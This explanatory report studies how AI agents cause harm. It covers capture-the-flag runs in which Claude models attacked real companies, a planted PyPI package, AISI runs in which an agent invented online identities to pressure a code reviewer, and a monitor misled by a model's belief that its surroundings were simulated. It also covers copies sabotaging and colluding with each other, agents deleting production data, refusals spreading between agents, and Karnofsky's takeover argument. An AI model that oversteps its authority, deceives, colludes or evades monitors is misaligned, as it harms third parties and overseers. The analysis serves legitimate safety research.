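All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs, took login credentials and reached a database of real user records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within an hour. One of them leaked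 credentials, which Claude used to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. But the incidents involved six runs, so about 1 in 23,500 runs went wrong. Someone estimating how many runs will go wrong needs the rate per run. The incident rate is closer to a count of independent events, because the four runs against one company arose from the same exercise and the same coincidence of names. With only three incidents, chance alone leaves wide uncertainty, and a standard 95% interval for the incident rate is about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

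In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the abort command didn't work. It then broke into an outside party's machine. The transcript came from a set that the July search had missed, so a rate that includes this incident would also have to add all the missed runs to the total of 141,006.

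A search can also miss misbehaviour in the transcripts it does cover. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it also saw misalignment in them, in the form of recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

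### Unauthorised actions in a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, with 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to accept the code.

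The average combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a rate as high as about 7%.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had made. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Applying the formula for independent runs to the 10 in 122 figure would therefore give a misleading answer.

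| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs searched | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with an event | 6, in 3 incidents | 10 |
| Rate per run | About 1 in 23,500 | About 1 in 12 |
| Internet access | In the incidents, open by mistake after Anthropic had told Claude there was none | Open on purpose |
| What counted as an event | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems | Unauthorised action against real people or organisations, even if it failed |

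AISI's rate per run is nearly 2,000 times higher than Anthropic's, but its agents weren't necessarily 2,000 times more inclined to misbehave. AISI counted failed attempts, including its most serious ones, so a count of successful break-ins would have been lower. It compared two particular simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task. More than a third of its runs used Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic's total may include many runs by weaker models on tasks that gave them no reason to look outside. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully said which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without that breakdown, nobody outside the company can work out a rate for Mythos 5 alone, the natural comparison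 for AISI's 21%.

### Whether test rates carry over to ordinary use

Both rates come from tests in which people told a model to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives reasons to expect less of this behaviour outside such tests. Cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times. The test runs lacked Claude Fable 5's hacking filters, which Anthropic later found would have stopped all three July incidents. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

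But models could also behave worse in ordinary use than in tests, because they can often recognise a test and may behave better in one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore score well on conventional tests.

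In Anthropic's incidents, suspecting a test seems to have had the opposite effect. Anthropic later recreated the situation in simulation and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. If the harm depends on that belief, the rate should be lower in ordinary work, where less looks artificial. It may not be zero, because Mythos 5 kept the belief even on the real internet.

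The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models software and data-engineering tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Customers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, and an agent with a missing password or a broken server is in a similar position.

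A test rate of this kind describes what a model does in one situation. To turn it into a deployment rate, an analyst has to multiply it by the share of ordinary runs in which that situation arises, then add up the results for all the situations that matter. Suppose the invented model from the previous section, which has 2,000,000 runs a year, misbehaves in 30% of impossible tasks that offer a way into outside systems. The company should expect 60 events a year if 1 ordinary run in 10,000 involves such a task, but fewer than one if only 1 in a million does. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in deployment.

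That share has to come from records of real use. A developer could sample its agents' work, count the runs with impossible tasks or unclear limits, and test the model on such cases in the same proportion, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards that customers have. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. They have also begun to replay agents' work, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, a second model imitates the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair was right only about half the time.

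Even so, the records describe what people asked of earlier models with earlier tools. If a company gives its agents a new power, such as control of a payment account, the old sessions contain no examples of its use, and reweighting them can't add any.

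## What changes when many copies of one model run at once

A rate per run treats each run as isolated. In a large deployment, thousands of copies work at the same time, sometimes on the same files, and one copy may act on what another has written. The risk formula already counts the extra runs that more copies produce. But copies working together may also achieve something that none could achieve alone, and a shared flaw may make many of them fail at once.

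### How many copies the chips can run

Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. The number depends on how much computing power the company has and how much each copy needs.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many tokens (words or parts of words) GPT-5 could produce per day as of October 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get 19 trillion.

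OpenAI's token output is harder to convert into an equivalent number of human workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers, but it may be worth less. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, and by that measure its output equalled that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These figures measure output on tasks that GPT-5 can do, not the number of running copies, since one fast copy that never stops could do the work of several people.

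A newer estimate by Li and Bye (2026), *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, does count copies, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips could be made with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

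These figures are closer to ceilings than to forecasts. Companies also need chips for training and research, data centres take time to build, and Li and Bye think there may not be demand for so many agents. The 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic in August 2026 are few by comparison, although that number excludes the agents its customers run.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million during 2025. A developer growing at that pace could approve a model in January and be able to run four times as many copies by December, without any change to the model that would prompt a new capability test.

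Newer models, however, often reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation and so reduces how many copies a given set of chips can run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that if each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The copies that do run are more capable. By Ord's rough rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and then given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer could perform like one trained with about 10²⁷, although extra reasoning often stops helping before that point.

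A company can make this choice separately for each task. It can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else, running a few very capable copies and many ordinary ones from the same weights. The price of a given level of performance has also dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a model that cost 100 times too much to run widely at its release would become affordable in a little under two years. The cost of heavy reasoning therefore limits the number of copies most in the months after a model comes out.

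### The argument from numbers alone

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, assumes a system that can do anything a remote worker can. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the computing power needed for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent chips to run more copies.

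People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thought that such a large population would probably find others out of people's reach, for instance by persuading human allies to rent them. Rival companies' AI systems might also keep each other in check, but not if they sided with one another against humans. Both of Karnofsky's answers rely on the copies acting together, which the post assumes without trying to prove. If they don't act together, several hundred million copies doing separate jobs for separate customers are a much smaller threat than one might expect from their number.

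The number of copies may be lower if each one does more reasoning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that computing clusters of the size projected for about 2027 could run millions of copies. He expects them to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed could do as much work as 100 million people, except where they had to wait for the physical world or slower software.

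### Repeated attempts and divided work

The simplest way for a group of copies to outdo a single copy is to make more attempts. If each run has a 1-in-50 chance of solving a problem, 100 independent runs have an 87% chance of solving it at least once. A group can therefore look reliable at a task that a single copy nearly always fails.

Repetition helps only if a single run has some chance of success and someone can recognise a success. An attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked. If 100 copies each write a business strategy and two of the strategies are good, a person still has to pick out those two. Forethought similarly says that longer reasoning helps most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as some mathematics and programming.

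Copies can also divide a job. Forty-five agents can search 45 parts of a large program in the time one agent needs for a single part, and no agent has to keep track of the whole program. This works less well if the parts depend on each other or if several agents do the same part. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a manufacturer can at least double its output by doubling all its inputs, whereas two research teams may make the same discovery, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

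### Experiments with teams of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on both kinds of work. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same instructions and could talk on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had agents search assigned sections of the code without contact with each other.

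With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the team, compared with three. But about half of the team's flaws were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the isolated agents to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The team could both communicate and choose where to search, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Anthropic did see signs of teamwork, as agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a team running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

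Mythos Preview's isolated agents and its team found only 12 flaws in common. Those 12 made up more than half of the isolated agents' findings but less than 5% of the team's, so a developer who ran only the isolated agents would have missed most of the flaws the model could find.

Agents did much worse when their work depended on each other's. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic compared five Claude models and three team structures, including one with an agent as chief executive. The team structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players could hardly understand the controls.

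As the teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed code changes made it into the game. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent teams opened 876 and 980 proposals but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only teams running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

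In another experiment, adding agents made the answers worse. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that would have changed their minds were each known to only one agent. To choose correctly, the agents had to share what only they knew and take each other's information seriously. Anthropic ran 400 rounds per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but with most models, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of rounds, below the 50% expected from chance. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85%.

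### What a test of one agent can miss

These results mean that a single-agent test can underestimate what a team will find in a search and overestimate how well a team will build something or make a decision, so a developer can't correct for this by lowering every threshold by the same amount.

For searches, testing the same agent more thoroughly may be enough. Within the core directories, the team needed about as many tokens per flaw as the isolated agents did, which suggests that testers could approximate much of a team's output by allowing many more attempts. The testing budget should match what people could spend after release. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, the team's whole search would have cost $270. Many attackers could afford even ten times that, so a test that stops after a few attempts represents only attackers with unusually little money or patience.

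Testing a single agent would not have predicted the group decisions. Every model scored close to 100% alone, so such a test would have found almost no difference between them, but their groups ranged from 17% to 85%. The jump to 85% came with a single model. If a developer considers a model safe partly because its copies work badly together, the next release could remove that reason, and only a test of several copies would reveal the change.

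In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the stronger concern that populations of agents could gain collective abilities that no individual agent has and that nobody approved. Anthropic's search for security flaws is weak evidence for this. The team of agents found many more flaws, but Anthropic only counted them and did not test whether a single agent with enough time could have found them all. To show a new collective ability, researchers would have to give one agent the same total budget and the same freedom to search, and find that it still failed.

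### When one flaw affects every copy

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too. This changes the danger even if the average number of failures stays the same.

If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of ten fail per day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and more than 25 fail on fewer than one day in 10,000. If the failures are fully correlated, no copies fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

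If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the average harm is the same too. But harm can grow faster than that, for example when too many systems need repair at once. If it grows with the square of the number failing together, the average harm under full correlation is 1% of 1,000², or 10,000 units a day. With independent failures it is about 110 units, of which 100 is the square of the average number of failures and 9.9 comes from day-to-day variation in that number. Full correlation therefore makes the expected harm about 91 times larger.

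Real copies are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *c* be the chance that a second copy fails on a day when a particular first copy has failed. Squaring the number of failures is the same as counting ordered pairs of failed copies, including each copy paired with itself. On average there are ten of these self-pairs. There are also 1,000 × 999 pairs of different copies, and both members of a pair fail with probability 0.01 × *c*. This gives:

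*average harm = 10 + 9,990 × c*

| Chance that a second copy fails if the first has | Average failures per day | Average harm, in units | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 110 | 1 |
| 2% | 10 | 210 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 10 | 1,009 | 9 times |
| 50% | 10 | 5,005 | 46 times |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 10 | 10,000 | 91 times |

With this many copies, even a weak correlation between failures can greatly increase expected harm. The 50% row could describe a faulty software update that reaches all 1,000 copies on one day in 50 and gives each a one-half probability of failing that day. The expected harm is then 46 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

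Shared weights can make copies fail together, and whether this adds to the risk depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If the first failure does all the damage, as when one copy publishes a password that every copy uses, correlation lowers the risk. At least one of the independent copies would publish the password almost every day, but fully correlated copies would do so on one day in 100. If harm begins only when at least 100 copies fail together, correlation raises the risk, because independent failures would practically never cause the harm, while fully correlated failures would still cause it on one day in 100.

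Shared weights also make attacks easier to repeat. An attacker who finds a message that makes one copy misbehave can send it to every other copy within reach. But a developer that discovers the flaw can retrain the model once and replace all the copies it hosts. The damage therefore depends partly on whether the attacker or the developer finds the flaw first.

### How alike the copies behave

In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model sometimes made the same choice even when they had many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. They could have given their branches of the code almost any name, but 18 chose exactly the same one, "mvp-game-loop", so two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. In a writing workshop where the agents had no guidance on subject, several in separate runs called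 their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The agents also made the same mistakes, which does more harm than duplicate names. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following paths of light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best over time by cooperating but are tempted to betray each other, all the agents settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed each other at the same time, and everyone's score collapsed.

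One test resembled the example in which harm grows faster than the number of failures. Agents had to submit jobs to a shared computer system that could handle only limited traffic. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One such program might have caused little trouble, but together they flooded the system. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

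Copies of a model don't always behave alike, however. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in only about a fifth of its runs. A model generates its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a very different result hours later. The 30 agents that started together with the same prompt were about as similar as agents can be. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and instructions and won't all run Claude.

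Using several different models helps only if they fail in different situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and the agent wasn't told that any of them might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A company using both would have some protection against a source of false information that reached all its agents. But most of the Claude models tested failed in the group-decision experiment, so swapping one for another would have helped little there. All of these models also come from the same developer, so the tests don't show how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

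### Conflict and cooperation between copies

Copies with the same weights can still work against each other, because each one follows its own instructions. Anthropic demonstrated this with a test based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing it and began to sabotage the other copies' work. The copies disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

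How these fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or were never settled. In some trials, even the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, first shut the other agents out by force, then undid this and agreed to a truce.

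Users did not always want a truce, either. In several trials, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other trials, agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained that their users' instructions conflicted, and asked the users to decide.

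Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes agents in a shared directory stopping their rivals and, in a related episode, refusals spreading from agent to agent through a shared notebook. Commentary by thezvi describes the models as refusing to find innovative misalignment techniques, work that safety researchers may need them to do.

The first episode is evidence of interference between agents, not of a common plan. The second shows that agents can influence each other through ordinary text left by an agent that has finished. This could make failures more correlated than shared weights alone would, because one agent's unusual decision can become part of the next agent's instructions. But copies of one model might also have refused independently if each had seen the same request. Researchers could measure the notebook's effect by giving the same task to agents with a blank notebook and comparing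 how many refused. Neither episode shows copies secretly cooperating against their developer. The agent in the UK test that left public offers of help for other agents came closer to deliberate cooperation.

The clearest case of copies cooperating at other people's expense comes from one of Anthropic's pricing experiments. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. Competition should have pushed prices down towards the wholesale cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

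Agents with the same weights formed a cartel in the pricing game, where each gained from cooperation, but turned to sabotage when rewriting the program, where their goals couldn't all be met. Whether copies cooperate therefore seems to depend heavily on their assigned goals, which weakens any argument that they will join forces simply because they are copies. But these experiments don't test Karnofsky's premise that the copies share an aim of their own, whatever their users have asked for, because Anthropic's agents got their aims from their prompts. A closer test would be to train an unwanted goal into a model, give its copies unrelated jobs and a way to communicate, and check whether they dropped those jobs to pursue the goal together.

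The agents' ability to interfere with each other also depended on their access. In the rewriting test, one copy of Mythos Preview noted that it had administrator rights and could use them to take away the others' access. If each agent had been able to change only its own files, none of the three copies could have locked the others out, even with the same conflicting instructions.

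## How tools and permissions set the harm an agent can do

An agent's access matters just as much when it works alone. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to delete files that a project no longer uses, and the agent deletes one that the company still needs. The same mistake can do no harm or take the company's service offline, depending on what the agent can access.

### One mistake in three settings

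In the first setting, the agent can only read the code repository. It can't delete the file itself, but it can recommend deleting it, and a person might follow the advice without checking. A smaller risk is that the agent finds a password in the repository and copies it into its answer or into a log that more people can see.

In the second setting, the agent can change code, and a person reviews each change before it goes into the product. The agent deletes the file in its own working copy and opens a pull request. If the reviewer spots the mistake, the product is unaffected. If not, the next release may break, but version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so a developer can usually restore the file in minutes. Version control can't restore files it never stored, such as files containing passwords, which developers usually keep out of it. Restoring the file also doesn't undo any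 harm the broken release did to customers.

In the third setting, the agent has internet access and production credentials, the passwords and keys to the systems customers are using. It may now mistake a live database for clutter and delete it. The company can recover if it has a backup that the agent couldn't touch. In a 2026 case cited in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased PocketOS's production database together with a backup on the same storage volume. Internet access also allows some harms that no backup can reverse. If a password leaks, the company can change it but can't take back customer records that someone has already used it to copy.

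The agent is equally capable, and equally prone to deleting the wrong thing, in all three settings. In the risk formula, the access share and the harm per event rise from one setting to the next, and the uncaught fraction rises when there is no longer a reviewer.

The harm an agent can do depends on the form of its access as well as the extent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that two sets of tools that look equally powerful can differ in how much damage one action does, how easily people can inspect it and whether they can reverse it. A mouse click may confirm a deletion while leaving little for an auditor to interpret. Typed commands are easier to log, but a single one can affect thousands of files.

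### Three levers outside the model

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a framework based on differences like these. It separates three things people can change without changing the model.

The first is the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what job it does there. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps select targets both work in a military environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. They also include critical infrastructure and AI research in this category. They advise whoever is responsible to decide whether a context is high-stakes, work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, and refuse some deployments outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

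The second way to limit harm is to restrict an agent's affordances, such as access to an email server. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs it and what else it would let the agent do. For instance, a tool for creating cloud accounts might let an agent give itself more computing power.

If the task does need the affordance, permissions can still limit its use. Here the playbook applies the principle of least privilege, a long-standing computer security rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires.

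Stix and colleagues would prefer a framework based on capabilities and propensities, but they don't think anyone can build an adequate one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a model would need to escape human control, and even when they agree on one, they may disagree about its parts, such as whether the model would have to be able to copy itself. They also don't know at what level each capability becomes dangerous, or how to set a threshold for several moderate capabilities that are dangerous together. A company doesn't need to resolve these questions to remove an agent's production password.

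The framework still requires some idea of a model's capabilities, because what an affordance makes possible depends on what the model can do with it. A web browser that a weak agent can only use for reading may let a stronger one break into other people's computers. The levers are easiest to use where almost any model could do the damage, as with a command that deletes a database.

The playbook also deals mainly with disasters much larger than a deleted database. Stix and colleagues classify one such deletion, along with an unrequested purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, as "deviation", meaning harm that people can contain fairly easily. They reserve "loss of control" for events that are very hard to contain or impossible to reverse, up to human extinction. Evidence that permissions limit ordinary accidents supports using the framework today, but it is weaker evidence that permissions would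 hold against a system capable of those larger harms.

### How agents come to hold more access

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May that access was routine, and the company said it made its developers more productive.

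The post divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, which engineers call the blast radius. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access. The total risk can therefore still rise, as Anthropic judged it had for Mythos Preview.

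Anthropic says it accepts more access because leaving a useful agent idle means losing the work it could have done, and that loss grows as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. This is a reasonable argument for granting access, but it gives nobody a reason to take access away later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said that their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio has a commercial interest in the problem, but the claim is plausible because a new restriction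 may break work that people already rely on, while nobody sees the accidents it prevents.

People also tend to give an agent more access after it behaves well with little. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 Yue connected it to a real inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing without approval. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction when it condensed its working memory. The agent began deleting emails and ignored messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. The weeks of testing had shown only how the agent behaved with an inbox small enough for it to remember its instructions.

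People who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions can start approving them out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission each time before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. A better measure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they can recognise trouble in time.

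An agent can gain access that nobody decided to grant. In Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents, a misconfiguration gave Claude its internet connection. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needs to contact the company's own servers to work, so Anthropic allowed it to. An outsider then showed that a user's files could be sent to a stranger's account over the same connection. Anthropic fixed the flaw and concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there. A list of approved destinations can therefore understate an agent's access even when the list is accurate.

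Agents can also give other agents access. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of users' reports about agent failures, includes 42 reports of agents exceeding their authority when they handed work to other agents, for example by giving them excessive permissions. These were only 0.6% of the reports, but users may often not know what permissions a second agent received.

### How often agents exceed their authority

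More access does harm only if agents sometimes use it in ways nobody wanted. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, measured how often agents do this. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for. They turned each into a task with a list of actions that would count as going too far, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks. In one, a user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error but hasn't authorised it to post there from the user's account.

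The test environment left the unauthorised actions technically possible, but each task also had an authorised way to finish it, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. Zhang and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and Z.ai (GLM 5.3), at both low and high reasoning effort. They ran each model in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Another model judged the results and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

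Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Combinations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authority. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

Higher stakes didn't reliably make the agents more careful either. In 91 pairs of similar tasks, they exceeded their authority 17.9% of the time when doing so directly harmed someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. By Zhang and colleagues' figures for the whole test, about 12% of all runs included a directly harmful unauthorised action. In another set of pairs, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted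 in their surroundings did (17.6%). A company that protects its agents only against attackers would miss many of these failures.

The 19.2% does not measure a rate for everyday use, because every task came from a situation in which an agent had already gone too far, or from a variation on one, and ordinary work may contain few such situations. On the other hand, the judge could miss some unauthorised actions because it counted only those on each task's list. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for days.

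Another test, by Qu and colleagues, shows how much the rate of unauthorised actions can depend on the software around a model. They gave coding agents 500 harmless jobs, such as cleaning up a folder, and did about 7,500 runs. In one scenario the folder held two junk files and the only copy of some production credentials, and agents in three of the four products tested deleted the credentials. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI usually let the agent carry on without asking, and their rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, had rates from 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product.

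Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands as one of their three harnesses, but it had no such advantage there, with average rates for all three between 18.1% and 19.7%. The tasks and models were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out controls that would block an unauthorised action, which suggests that the low rates in the other test came from OpenHands being set up to ask, and that someone who turns this off shouldn't expect the same low rates.

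In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents chose whether to ask the user. Those that asked before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking probably helped, since the simulated user refused unauthorised proposals. But agents inclined to ask may also be more cautious in other ways, so forcing every agent to ask might not produce the same improvement.

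Clear instructions can also make a large difference. On matched tasks, Claude Code took unauthorised actions in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed the passage on what it was allowed to do, and in none when they left it in. But users rarely write such a passage, and an agent can lose an instruction during a long task, as happened with Yue's inbox.

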